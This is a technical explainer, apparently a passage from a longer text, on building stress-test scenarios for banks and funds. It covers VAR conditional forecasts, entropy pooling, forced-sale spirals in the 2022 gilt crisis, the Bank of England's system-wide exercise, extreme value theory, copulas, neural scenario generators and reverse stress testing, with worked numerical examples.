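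A bank's capital scenario usually runs for years, so the analyst needs paths for the variables, not one-day moves. A common tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable's value this quarter is a weighted sum of all the variables' values in recent quarters, plus an unpredictable shock. To see what happens if the oil price follows a certain path, the analyst looks for shocks that would produce that path, then runs them through all the equations to get the paths of output, credit spreads and the other variables.

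Many different sequences of shocks produce the same path. Suppose oil growth carries over by half from one quarter to the next, and a typical quarterly shock is 10%. The scenario puts oil growth 20 percentage points above the central forecast in the second quarter but leaves the first quarter open. The analyst could use one shock of twice the typical size in the second quarter, or one of four times the typical size in the first. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the most likely sequence is the one with the smallest sum of squares:

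| Shock in quarter 1 | Shock in quarter 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The most likely path therefore has oil growth 8 points above forecast in the first quarter. Half of that carries over to the second quarter, when a new 16% shock brings oil growth to 20 points above forecast.

Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, pointed out that forecasters had been publishing only this most likely path, and derived the whole distribution. If the conditions on the path are R′ε = *r*, where ε is the list of future shocks and R records how much each shock contributes to each condition, then the shocks have mean R(R′R)⁻¹*r* and variance I − R(R′R)⁻¹R′. In the oil example, R is (0.5, 1) and *r* is 2, so R′R is 1.25 and the mean is (0.8, 1.6), as in the table. The variance measures how much the shocks can differ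 from that mean while meeting the conditions.

The formula treats the model's coefficients as known, but they are estimated from a limited number of quarters. Waggoner and Zha show that the scenario itself carries information about the coefficients, because some sets of coefficients make the specified path much more likely than others. Drawing plausible sets from the data alone and applying the formula to each therefore gives the wrong distribution. In their method, the computer draws a future path using the current coefficients, re-estimates the coefficients as though that path had already happened, and repeats both steps thousands of times. They also allow conditions that are ranges, such as an interest rate between 4% and 6%. The simplest way to handle a range is to simulate paths without imposing the condition and keep those that fall inside the range. This is slow for a rare event, since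 a condition that holds in one path out of 1,000 requires a million simulations to yield 1,000 usable paths.

None of this helps if relationships change in a crisis, because the model's coefficients are averages over the whole sample and its shocks have the same distribution in every quarter. Suppose credit spreads widen by 20 basis points for each 10% fall in shares in normal times and by 60 basis points in a crisis. The sample has 76 normal quarters, in which shares typically move 5%, and four crisis quarters, in which they typically move 15%. An ordinary regression weights each quarter by the square of the share move, so the normal quarters get a total weight of 76 × 25 = 1,900 and the crisis quarters get 4 × 225 = 900. The estimate is (1,900 × 20 + 900 × 60) / 2,800, or about 33 basis points. If shares fall 30%, the model predicts that spreads will widen by about 99 basis points, but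 they would widen by 180 under the crisis relationship.

The analyst could estimate the model on the crisis quarters alone, but that would leave only four observations. Drawing many sets of coefficients helps by widening the range of forecasts, but every simulated quarter still comes from a single set of linear equations that applies in both calm and crisis.

### Specifying what caused the move

A VAR that starts from an oil price path mixes together all the reasons why oil prices have risen in the past. For many scenarios this is the wrong mixture. Suppose two kinds of shock drive oil and economic output. A typical supply disruption raises the oil price by 8% and lowers output by 0.3%. A typical surge in demand raises the oil price by 6% and raises output by 0.4%. The two are independent. Here is what the model gives for output when the oil price rises by 20%:

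| Cause of the rise | Supply shock | Demand shock | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified (most likely mix) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.0% |
| Supply disruption only | 2.5 | 0 | −0.75% |
| Demand surge only | 0 | 3.3 | +1.3% |

If the cause is unspecified, the model predicts that a 20% jump in oil prices leaves output unchanged, because the effects of supply and demand happen to cancel. This is a poor forecast for a war that closes a strait, which disrupts supply. A structural scenario avoids the problem by specifying both the path and the shock that drives it. The analyst usually lets the other shocks vary as they normally do instead of setting them to zero. In the example, output then still falls by 0.75% on average, but with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points.

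However, the data alone don't identify the shocks. A second analyst might believe that a supply disruption raises oil by 6% and lowers output by 0.4%, and that a demand surge raises oil by 8% and output by 0.3%. These numbers imply the same volatilities for oil and output as the first analyst's, and the same zero correlation between them, so data on volatilities and correlations can't show which analyst is right. Yet in the scenario, the second analyst's supply disruption lowers output by 1.3%, compared with the first analyst's 0.75%. Waggoner and Zha prove that, in models of this kind, the way an analyst separates the shocks affects forecasts that condition on the shocks but not forecasts that condition only on the variables. A reviewer of a structural scenario should therefore ask how the analyst told supply from demand, and should see the result under at least one other reasonable choice.

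Specifying the cause removes one reason why correlations seem to change. Oil prices and output move in opposite directions after a supply disruption and in the same direction after a surge in demand, so their correlation shifts when the mix of shocks changes. A structural model with fixed responses can account for that, but not for a change in how strongly the economy responds to a given shock. Kilian and colleagues estimated that oil disruptions have hurt US growth less since 1980, and such a model would have got the effect of a disruption wrong even if the analyst had identified the shock correctly.

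### Reweighting history

Meucci (2008), in *Fully Flexible Views*, proposed entropy pooling, a method that does not rely on normal distributions or linear equations. The analyst starts from a list of past or simulated outcomes, each with a probability, and states a view, such as an average oil price rise of 20%. The method keeps the outcomes the same and changes their probabilities as little as possible to make the view true.

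The measure of change is relative entropy, the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) over all the outcomes, where *p* is the old probability and *q* the new one. For a view about an average, the answer has a simple form: each extra 10% on the oil price multiplies an outcome's probability by the same factor. The analyst only has to find the factor that makes the average come out right, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here is an invented history of 100 months:

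| Months | Oil price | Shares | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | +1% | 90% | 42.5% |
| 8 | +10% | −2% | 8% | 10.1% |
| 2 | +40% | −15% | 2% | 47.5% |

The factor is about 2.66, so the weight on months with a 40% rise increases about 50-fold (2.66⁴) relative to the ordinary months. The average oil price change rises from 1.6% to 20%, and the average share return falls from +0.4% to −6.9%.

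The method is convenient for a bank with complicated derivatives because only the weights change. The bank can value its portfolio once in every outcome and reuse those values for each new view. *Fully Flexible Views* stresses that no repricing is ever needed. The method can also reproduce some changes in correlation. If shares and oil moved together in normal months and in opposite directions during oil crises, giving the crises more weight moves the estimated correlation towards its crisis value. A VAR with constant coefficients would average the two relationships.

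But the example also shows that the forecast may depend on very little evidence. Two of the 100 months now carry almost half the weight. If shares had risen by 5% in one of those months instead of falling by 15%, the forecast would be −2.2% instead of −6.9%. The analyst should therefore report the dates of the few most important outcomes and how much weight they carry.

A view about an average is also not quite a scenario. After the reweighting, oil has a 42.5% chance of not moving and a 47.5% chance of rising by 40%, but no month has the average rise of 20%. An analyst who wants to know what happens if oil rises by at least 30% can state that as the view. Entropy pooling then splits all the weight equally between the two crisis months, which is the same as averaging the past cases that qualify.

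The method also can't use outcomes that aren't on the list. No set of weights on these 100 months could produce an average oil rise of 50%, or a crisis in which oil and shares both rise by 40%. If the next crisis brings a combination that has never happened, reweighting will miss it. The analyst may not notice, because the method will still return a precise answer for any view that the old outcomes can satisfy. Meucci, Ardia and Keel, in *Fully flexible extreme views*, reduce the problem by replacing the list of simulated outcomes with a grid that extends far into the tails. The analyst then needs some basis other than past data for the probabilities on the outer parts of the grid.

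### How forced sales make a shock bigger

Statistical methods estimate how prices have moved together, but in a crisis, part of the move comes from investors who have to sell, and how much they have to sell depends on what they own and owe at the time. Much of the pressure to sell comes from margin calls. An investor who has borrowed to buy bonds, or who holds derivatives, must hand over cash or other assets when the position loses value. If the investor doesn't have enough, it has to sell something, which lowers prices further and causes more margin calls.

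Suppose every 1% fall in bond prices forces investors to sell £2 billion of bonds, and every £1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.2%. Then each 1% fall causes a further fall of 0.4%. An initial fall of 5% leads to another 2%, then 0.8%, and so on, for a total of 5% / (1 − 0.4), or 8.3%. If investors have smaller cash reserves, so that each 1% fall forces £4 billion of sales, the total is 5% / (1 − 0.8), or 25%. Doubling the sales forced by each 1% fall therefore triples the total fall in prices. If each 1% fall forced £5 billion of sales, prices would keep falling until somebody stepped in to buy.

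UK government bonds, known as gilts, went through a spiral like this in September 2022. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts so that the schemes' assets rise and fall with the cost of future pensions. When gilt prices dropped, the funds faced margin calls and sold gilts to meet them. Pension schemes and LDI funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks.

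An analyst forecasting the market response from pre-2022 gilt prices would have had almost no warning of this. The size of the spiral depended on how much the funds had borrowed and how quickly pension schemes could send them money.

### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

One way to find out what investors would do is to ask them. The Bank of England (2024) did so in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which involved about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. In the scenario, a geopolitical shock hits markets for ten business days, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults. Gilt yields rise by 115 basis points, slightly less than in 2022, and spreads on sterling corporate bonds widen by 130 basis points, about as much as in March 2020. Markets had not seen these two moves together before.

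The Bank ran the exercise in two rounds. In the first, it gave the firms a day-by-day story with paths for about 40 market variables, and each firm worked out its losses, its margin calls and what it would buy or sell. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of the whole market, and found that firms wanted to sell far more corporate bonds than anyone wanted to buy. The spreads in its scenario were therefore too narrow to be consistent with the firms' answers. For the second round, it widened the spreads, made borrowing harder, and asked the firms again.

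Investors other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, nearly all of it on pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers. They met most of the calls by pledging bonds they already owned, so the calls had little effect on prices at first. But many then wanted to rebuild their reserves at once. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and the schemes raised most of it by selling assets, so the reserves had only delayed some of the forced selling.

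What happened next differed between markets:

| | Gilts | Sterling corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Mainly banks, and some hedge funds | Mainly banks, which would hold only about £4 billion |
| Result | £4.7 billion of sales found buyers | About £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer |
| What would have changed it | Another £0.5 billion of sales of long-dated gilts would have used up the banks' remaining appetite at existing trading costs | After a further price fall, about £2 billion still had no buyer |

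The Bank of England calls the outcome in corporate bonds a "jump to illiquidity". Most of the sellers needed cash or wanted to get rid of particular bonds, so lower prices did not deter them. Investors who might have bought at a bargain price said they would need weeks or months to check the borrowers and find the money. A model estimated on normal trading would not capture this delay, because in normal trading a lower price soon attracts buyers. Prices had to fall a long way to attract buyers, but the fall did not set off a large new round of margin calls and sales, so the spiral in the earlier arithmetic was weak.

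The exercise also showed that firms were counting on loans that other firms would refuse to make. Investors often raise cash through repo, in which they sell a bond and agree to buy it back later at a set price, which works like a secured loan. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo borrowing to meet urgent needs. According to the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused. The banks had the money but worried about who might default next. A pension scheme running its own stress test would have assumed it could get the loan, and so would have overestimated its safety.

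Investors also made mistakes by being too cautious. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, collect a deposit called initial margin and raise it when markets become volatile. The banks that deal with them directly based their estimates on past crises, and their median estimate of the increase was nine times what the clearing houses expected. Deposits had risen by 40% worldwide in early 2020, but the clearing houses' models already included the turmoil of 2020 and 2022, so another shock of the same kind would not raise deposits by much. The response to a shock can therefore weaken once institutions have adapted to an earlier one, and a scenario that copies the old response will be too severe in that respect.

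Diversification helped less in the Bank's scenario than it had in the 2022 crisis. That crisis centred on sterling markets, and Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like* recounts that some pension schemes raised cash by selling overseas assets. The Bank's scenario hit markets everywhere, so those assets fell too. Schemes that had hedged their foreign currency also risked margin calls on the hedges.

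These results are based on what firms said they would do when they had time to think. The Bank of England accepts that bankers in a real crisis might be less willing to buy. The firms were also mostly large, and banks would favour large firms when deciding whom to keep lending to. Both factors probably make the results too mild. The exercise did not try to estimate losses on bank loans, which would take longer than two weeks to appear.

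The results also go out of date quickly, because firms' positions can change even when the scenario and the past price data stay the same. The exercise used positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they were borrowing. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that if banks then cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion of additional gilts. That would more than double the sales in the original exercise and use up all the banks' remaining capacity to buy, so there might not be enough buyers.

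## Generating scenarios more extreme than the data

A bank that builds scenarios by replaying a past crisis or drawing past days at random can never get a one-day loss larger than the worst day in its records would cause. *Assessing Extreme Risk using Stochastic Simulation of Extremes* (2024) points out that this amounts to assuming no future crisis will be worse than the past ones.

That assumption fails quite often. If the records cover 2,500 trading days, about ten years, and the next 250 days come from the same distribution, the chance that they include a new worst day is 250 / 2,750, or 9%, by the same reasoning as for the fifth oil shock. Over the next ten years, the chance is 50%.

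Rescaling past returns can produce scenarios more extreme than any in the data. Filtered historical simulation multiplies each past return by the ratio of today's volatility to the volatility at the time. If shares once fell 8% when daily volatility was 2%, and volatility is now 3%, the method turns the fall into 12%. The extra four points come from assuming that shocks keep the same size relative to volatility. If volatility is now 1%, the same assumption shrinks the fall to 4%, which is too mild for a stress test. *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk* (2026) therefore recommends against rescaling when the aim is to preserve a turbulent period. It also shows that even plain historical simulation needs more assumptions than people usually mention.

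### Estimating the tail of one variable

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any in the sample. Its central result is that, for a wide class of distributions, the tail beyond a high threshold has a simple shape with very few parameters, which an analyst can estimate from the largest observations alone.

Heavy tails follow a Pareto distribution. If a loss has passed the threshold *t*, the chance that it exceeds a larger value *r* is (*t*/*r*)^*s*. Here *s* is the tail index, and a smaller *s* means a heavier tail. With *s* = 2.5, a loss is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times less likely to exceed 2*r* than to exceed *r*.

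Here is an invented record of 1,000 trading days. A share index lost more than 2% on ten of them:

2.1%, 2.2%, 2.3%, 2.5%, 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.2%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 6.0%.

The Hill estimator, a standard way to find *s*, divides each loss by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results and inverts the average. Here the average is 0.40, so *s* is about 2.5. Since losses above 2% occur on 1% of days, the chance of losing more than 10% in a day is 1% × (2/10)^2.5, or about 0.018%, which is roughly one trading day in 22 years. On one day in 10,000, the index would be expected to lose more than 2% × 100^(1/2.5), or 12.6%, about twice the loss on the worst day on record.

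Ten losses are too few to estimate *s* precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.3, which puts the one-in-10,000 loss anywhere between 6% and 95%. With 100 such losses in 10,000 days and the same estimate of *s*, that loss would be between 9% and 19%. But 10,000 days is 40 years, and the market was different in the early ones. Both intervals also treat the losses as independent, but bad days tend to cluster, so the ten losses may come from only two or three episodes.

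The estimate also depends on the shape assumed for the tail. If the tail is exponential, so that each extra percentage point of loss makes a day rarer by the same factor, the same ten losses give a one-in-10,000 loss of 7.3% instead of 12.6%. Ten losses are too few to show which shape is right. Lowering the threshold would add data, but the added days may not belong to the tail.

Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, measured the error in a case where the heavy tail was real. They drew 1,000 observations of ten variables from a known distribution and used the 100 most extreme to estimate a portfolio's losses. They assumed a Pareto tail for the size of the moves and used a neural network for the mix of variables. These are the results of 1,000 repetitions:

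| Chance of a larger loss | True loss | Median estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.48 | 2.55 | 2.33 to 2.82 |
| 1% | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.35 to 5.83 |
| 0.1% | 11.92 | 13.03 | 9.11 to 18.09 |

The average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases is even harder to estimate. The true value is 18.7, and the estimates run from 12.8 to 37.3. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the researchers trained the neural network only once and reused it in every repetition.

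Gupta and Deo warn that their method may fail if different mechanisms dominate at different levels of severity. In the gilt crisis of 2022, for example, only large price falls set off the spiral of forced sales. An analyst who fits a tail to the small falls will probably conclude that large ones are much rarer than they are.

### Variables that crash together

A portfolio usually depends on many variables, and its worst losses tend to come when several of them move against it at once. The analyst therefore needs both an accurate tail for each variable and a copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how variables move together, separate from their individual distributions.

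The Gaussian copula, a common choice, converts each variable to a percentile and links the percentiles as if they came from normal distributions with given correlations. The *t* copula works similarly but also multiplies all the variables by one shared random amount, which is occasionally very large. When that amount is very large, all the variables become extreme together, much as they do when volatility jumps across the market.

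Take two share markets with the correlation in the copula set to 0.5. The table gives the chance that the second market has a fall of a certain rarity when the first one does:

| Rarity of the fall in each market | Gaussian copula | *t* copula (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 24% | 36% |
| 1 day in 100 | 13% | 33% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 5% | 32% |

As the falls get rarer, this chance approaches a limit called the coefficient of tail dependence. For this *t* copula the limit is about 31%. For a Gaussian copula it is zero unless the correlation is perfect, so the most extreme falls almost never coincide under that model. Each market alone behaves identically in the two models, but both markets have a one-in-1,000 fall on the same day about once in 74 years under the Gaussian copula and once in 13 years under the *t* copula.

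It is hard to tell from data which copula is better. In 1,000 days, the Gaussian copula predicts 1.3 days on which both markets have a one-in-100 fall, and the *t* copula predicts 3.3, so a record with two such days is consistent with either. Raising the Gaussian copula's correlation would bring it closer to the *t* copula at one chosen level, but would overstate how closely the markets move together on ordinary days.

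The wrong copula also produces the wrong kind of scenario. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) tests a Gaussian copula with the correct individual distributions and covariances in a small insurance example. The copula still misses the combinations of losses that cause trouble in the true model. A bank relying on such scenarios might prepare for one very bad market when the real danger is several fairly bad markets at once.

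### Stretching past bad days

Deo's alternative doesn't require the analyst to choose a copula. It starts from the observed samples and pushes them further out. Each sample is a list of risk factors, all zero or positive and measured so that larger means worse. The analyst also needs a loss function, which gives the loss for any sample, a loss threshold, and a stretch *s* greater than 1. (This *s* has nothing to do with the tail index.) The steps are:

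1. For each factor *z* in a sample, compute *k* = log(1 + *z*) / log(1 + *z*max), where *z*max is the largest factor in that sample.
2. Multiply the factor by *s*^*k*.
3. Calculate the loss for the stretched sample, and keep the sample if its loss exceeds the threshold.
4. Use the samples that remain as the scenarios, with equal weights.

Take the sample (3, 1) and a stretch of 1.5. The largest factor always has *k* = 1, so 3 becomes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. For the other factor, *k* is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and 1 becomes 1.5^0.5, or about 1.22. The stretched sample is (4.5, 1.22). If the loss is simply the sum of the factors and the threshold is 5, four samples give these results:

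| Sample | Loss before | Stretched sample | Loss after | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (4.5, 1.22) | 5.72 | Yes |
| (2, 2) | 4 | (3, 3) | 6 | Yes |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | (3, 0.58) | 3.58 | No |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | No |

None of the original samples passed the threshold, but the analyst now has two scenarios that do. One is a large shock to one factor and the other is a moderate shock to both factors, because the original samples contained both patterns.

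The exponent *k* is there because factors can have different tails. A 50% larger move might be slightly rarer for one factor and enormously rarer for another. For very large moves, the exponent keeps the factors in step: if the stretch turns a one-in-100 move in one factor into a one-in-1,000 move, it does the same for the others. The theory behind this, large deviations, is about how rare events happen when they do happen. As the loss threshold rises, nearly all the probability of exceeding it gathers around the likeliest combinations of factors. Deo proves that the stretch leaves those combinations unchanged while making large losses more frequent. (Searching directly for the likeliest cause of a given loss is a separate technique, reverse stress testing.)

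The proof also roughly shows how far to stretch. A stretch of *s* raises the chance of exceeding the threshold from *p* to about *p* to the power 1/*s*^α, where α describes how quickly the heaviest of the individual tails thins out. With α = 1.2, a stretch of 2 raises a 0.1% chance to about 5%, so 1,000 samples should yield about 50 scenarios instead of one. In the experiments, Deo chose the smallest stretch that gave roughly 50 scenarios.

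### How well the stretched samples matched

The main experiment uses a simulated reinsurance market in which 30 agents share the losses on ten insured objects. The total loss is the sum of the amounts by which agents' losses exceed their capital. Deo drew between 250 and 1,000 samples from a known model, generated scenarios from them, and compared the resulting losses with those in a million draws from the same model. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

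At the 99.9% loss threshold, which the true model exceeds once in 1,000 draws, the stretched samples stayed close to the true distribution of losses. A Gaussian copula with the correct individual distributions produced no losses above the threshold in 100,000 draws, while the true model would produce about 100. By the rule of three, the copula's probability of such a loss is below about 0.003%, which is at least 33 times too low. Resampling didn't help much either, because 250 samples contain a loss that large only about a quarter of the time.

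A second experiment covers 30 banks that owe one another money, with 20 outside sources of loss. A bank that cannot pay in full passes some of its losses on to the banks it owes. Deo tested three patterns of lending: one hub linked to every other bank, a tightly linked core with a periphery, and links between all the banks. At the 99% threshold, the stretched samples were more accurate than the Gaussian copula and resampling for all three patterns. In further tests at 99.9%, they also came close to the correct share of institutions in distress and the correct concentration of losses. Checking both is useful because a supervisor would respond differently to one ruined bank than to twenty weakened ones.

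The comparison with the Gaussian copula flatters the method, though. Deo generated the data from a *t* copula, whose joint extremes a Gaussian copula can't reproduce, and did not try fitting a *t* copula to the samples. Gupta and Deo included a somewhat fairer rival, a fitted multivariate *t* distribution, when they tested their own generator. They asked how one portfolio's losses behave when another portfolio is in its worst 5%. The score is the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions, so lower is better. With 500 observations the two methods nearly tied, at 0.071 for the generator and 0.078 for the fitted distribution. With 1,000 the generator won easily, by 0.041 to 0.125. (Oddly, the fitted distribution did worse with more data.)

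All these tests use simulated data, so the researchers could check their results against known correct answers. Nobody has such answers for real markets, where backtests mostly cover milder events.

Deo's proof also depends on several conditions that a real portfolio may not meet. The individual tails have to be fairly light and thin out in a regular way, which excludes the Pareto tails of the earlier example, though Gupta and Deo's generator handles those. At high levels of stress, doubling all the factors has to roughly double the loss, or at least multiply it by some fixed amount. A portfolio with insurance that caps its losses would not meet this condition.

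The result also depends on the units, because of the 1 in log(1 + *z*). Suppose a sample consists of moves of 3% and 1%. A stretch of 1.5 increases the smaller move by 22% if the moves are entered in percentage points (3 and 1), by 15% if they are entered as decimals (0.03 and 0.01), and by 39% if they are entered in basis points (300 and 100). The theory concerns moves so large that this difference disappears, but the moves in real samples are not that large, so it makes sense to try more than one scale and see whether the scenarios change much.

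Multiplying a 70% fall in a share price by 1.5 gives an impossible fall of 105%. Multiplying the change in the logarithm of the price by 1.5 instead avoids this. The price then drops to 0.3^1.5 of its starting level, a fall of 84%.

### Neural generators

A neural generator learns from data how to turn random numbers into market scenarios. It can handle hundreds of assets without the analyst specifying a distribution. But ordinary training optimizes the match to the whole distribution, and the rarest outcomes barely affect that match. Suppose the worst 0.1% of outcomes are losses of 50%, and a generator produces losses of only 10% in their place. It understates the losses that matter most by a factor of five, but this adds only 0.04 percentage points to the error averaged over all outcomes.

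*Tail-GAN* (Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the training objective. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces scenarios and a second evaluates them. The second network compares value-at-risk and expected shortfall (the average loss beyond value-at-risk) for a list of trading strategies. Some strategies hold a fixed portfolio, and others buy and sell as prices move.

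The researchers tested the network on simulated and real market data. In the main simulated test, with five assets and 50,000 training samples, its risk estimates for the worst 5% of outcomes were off by 4.6% on average. That is accurate, but it is weak evidence about one-in-1,000 losses, and few markets have 50,000 comparable days to learn from. The scenarios might also be less reliable for a strategy unlike those on the list.

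*Diffusion Factor Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that there are often more shares than days of useful data. A diffusion model adds noise to real returns until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. The trained network can then turn pure noise into new returns. Chen and colleagues build in the assumption that a few common factors drive most share returns, so the network has much less to learn.

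In a test on 2,048 simulated assets with 16 factors, the model's estimates of the factors' strength had an average error of 14.4% with 512 samples, compared with 16.0% for estimates made directly from the data. The advantage disappeared with 4,096 samples. A second test used daily US share returns from 2001 to 2024, with the model retrained every year on the previous five years. Portfolios chosen with the generated data earned 0.98 units of return per unit of volatility before trading costs, about twice as much as a portfolio invested equally in every share.

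This is good evidence that the model improves estimates of average returns and covariances, but it doesn't show whether the model can simulate crashes, because a portfolio can do well even if the generated data contain nothing like 2008. The model's mathematical guarantees also assume that the factors have tails about as thin as a normal distribution's, and that the rest of each return is normally distributed. *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model* shows theoretically that existing diffusion models have trouble with tails in both training and generation.

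Even with a suitable design, the tail of a neural generator can be unstable. According to *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), training noise can distort the low-probability regions, so versions of the same model saved at different points in training may give different estimates of extreme losses. The paper proposes combining samples from several saved versions. A reviewer can quickly test for this instability by comparing the one-in-1,000 loss from two versions. If it differs a lot, neither figure is very reliable.

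*Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) argues that many risk measures depend on the whole distribution, not just the tail, and that users should judge a generator by the features that matter for their decision. A bank setting aside capital against a crash could focus on the average loss in the tail, while the order in which losses arrive might matter more to a fund that has to meet daily margin calls.

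A newer approach trains the network to search for severe scenarios instead of imitating the data. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) uses a network that builds each scenario step by step and is trained to produce many kinds of high-scoring scenarios. Other search methods tend to settle on a few kinds. On data from 1996 to 2023, the network beat those methods on diversity, realism and coverage of tail risks. But the data include only three crises, so any measure of realism is based on few examples.

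### Mechanisms missing from the data

None of these methods can produce a mechanism that is absent from both its data and its model. In the earlier example of forced bond sales, an initial price fall of 5% grew to 8.3%. Stretching the 8.3% fall by a factor of 1.5 gives a scenario with a 12.5% fall. But if investors have since run down their cash, so that each fall forces twice as many sales, the same initial shock leads to a 25% fall. A better generator would not help, because the old prices contain no evidence of the change.

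The analyst can do better by generating only the initial shocks and calculating the forced sales separately, from what investors own and owe today. In Deo's bank network, for example, the generator produces the losses that come from outside, and the loss function calculates which banks then fail to pay one another. A scenario built this way can include a chain of defaults that has never happened, as long as somebody has written it into the model.

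## Working backwards from a loss to the events that could cause it

A reverse stress test starts with a loss and looks for what could cause it, whereas the methods so far start with an event or a set of market moves and work out the loss. A fund might ask what could cost it 30% of its value, or a bank what could lower its CET1 ratio by three percentage points, and the analyst then looks for market moves that would have that effect. Because the analyst fixes the damage first, nobody can settle for a scenario that the bank survives.

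A large loss has countless possible causes, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, look for the most probable set of moves among all those that lose at least the given amount. (The journal *Quantitative Finance* published the final version in 2015.)

### The likeliest way to lose £30 million

Suppose a fund has £60 million in shares and £40 million in bonds. Shares have an annual volatility of 18% and bonds 8%, with a correlation of 0.5, and their moves follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The fund could lose £30 million in a year if shares fell 50% and bonds didn't move, if bonds fell 75% and shares didn't move, or if smaller falls in both added up to that loss.

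The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a combination of moves lies from the average, in standard deviations, allowing for correlation. If *u* and *v* are the falls in shares and bonds, each divided by its own volatility, and ρ is the correlation, the distance *d* is given by:

*d*² = (*u*² − 2ρ*uv* + *v*²) / (1 − ρ²)

Under a normal distribution, the probability density is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2), so the likeliest combination is the one with the smallest *d*.

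With any number of factors, let *z* be the list of falls, Σ their covariance matrix, *c* the amount invested in each and ℓ the loss. The analyst has to minimise *z*′Σ⁻¹*z*, which is *d*², subject to *c*′*z* = ℓ. At the minimum, Σ⁻¹*z* must be proportional to *c*. Otherwise the analyst could shift a little of the loss from one factor to another and get closer to the average. So *z* = λΣ*c* for some number λ, and putting this into *c*′*z* = ℓ gives λ = ℓ / (*c*′Σ*c*). The answer is:

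*z*\* = ℓ × Σ*c* / (*c*′Σ*c*)

Each factor's fall is therefore the loss, times the factor's covariance with the portfolio's loss, divided by the variance of the portfolio's loss. For the fund:

- Shares: 60 × 0.0324 + 40 × 0.0072 = 2.232
- Bonds: 60 × 0.0072 + 40 × 0.0064 = 0.688
- Variance of the loss: 60 × 2.232 + 40 × 0.688 = 161.4, a standard deviation of £12.7 million

Shares fall by 30 × 2.232 / 161.4, or about 41%, and bonds by 30 × 0.688 / 161.4, or about 13%. The distance is 30 / 12.7, or about 2.4 standard deviations. Here is how some other ways of losing £30 million compare:

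| Shares | Bonds | Distance | Density compared with the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −41% | −13% | 2.4 | 100% |
| −45% | −7.5% | 2.5 | 67% |
| −35% | −22.5% | 2.9 | 26% |
| −50% | 0% | 3.2 | 9% |

The most likely combination is a 41% fall in shares and a 13% fall in bonds, but the fund shouldn't treat these figures as exact, because a 45% fall in shares with a 7.5% fall in bonds is two-thirds as likely.

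The answer also depends on the correlation between shares and bonds. If it were −0.3 instead of 0.5, the most likely way to lose £30 million would be a 50% fall in shares with bonds almost unchanged, and the chance of losing at least that much in a year would drop from 0.9% to 0.2%. A manager whose data come from years in which bonds rose when shares fell would miss the scenario in which both fall.

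Heavier tails change the probability but not necessarily the scenario. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019), one of several works to use the Mahalanobis distance, notes that it also suits Student's *t* distribution.

If we replace the normal distribution with a *t* distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same volatilities, the most likely falls are still 41% and 13%, but the chance of losing at least £30 million rises from 0.9% to 1.4%.

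### Learning from past bad days

The formula needs a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate with hundreds of factors and mostly reflects ordinary days. Glasserman and colleagues avoid estimating this matrix by averaging the factor moves on only those past days when the portfolio lost at least the given amount.

That average is too severe to be the most likely scenario, because it includes days when the loss was well above the threshold. In the fund example with normal distributions, losses of at least £30 million average £34.3 million, with shares down 47%. The researchers therefore multiply the average by a correction. If the factors follow a *t* distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the correction approaches (ν − 1)/ν as losses get very large. They put ν at 5 to 7 for market data, which gives a correction of 0.80 to 0.86. For a normal distribution the correction approaches 1, but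 so slowly that in the fund example it is still 30 / 34.3, or about 0.88.

The method also gives an error range. Suppose ten past days qualify, and shares fell 4% on seven of them and 9% on three, an average of 5.5%. The analyst gives the days different sets of weights, each adding up to one, to produce other averages. To score a set, the analyst multiplies each weight by ten, then multiplies the results together. Equal weights score 1, and any other set scores less. For a single factor, the 95% range contains every average that some set of weights can produce with a score of at least 0.147, which here is 4.4% to 7.0%. If ν is 6, the correction multiplies these figures by 5/6, so the likeliest fall is 4.6%, with a range of 3.7% to 5.9%. The range extends further upwards than downwards because the large falls are few and far from the rest.

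This method only works for losses as large as those already in the data. For larger losses, Glasserman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation at several rising thresholds and extrapolating, but this again involves the difficulties of estimating a tail from a few observations. They also warn against relying on one scenario, even the most likely one, and produce more by mixing past bad days with random weights. A mixture can combine moves in new proportions, but no factor can move further than its largest move on those days.

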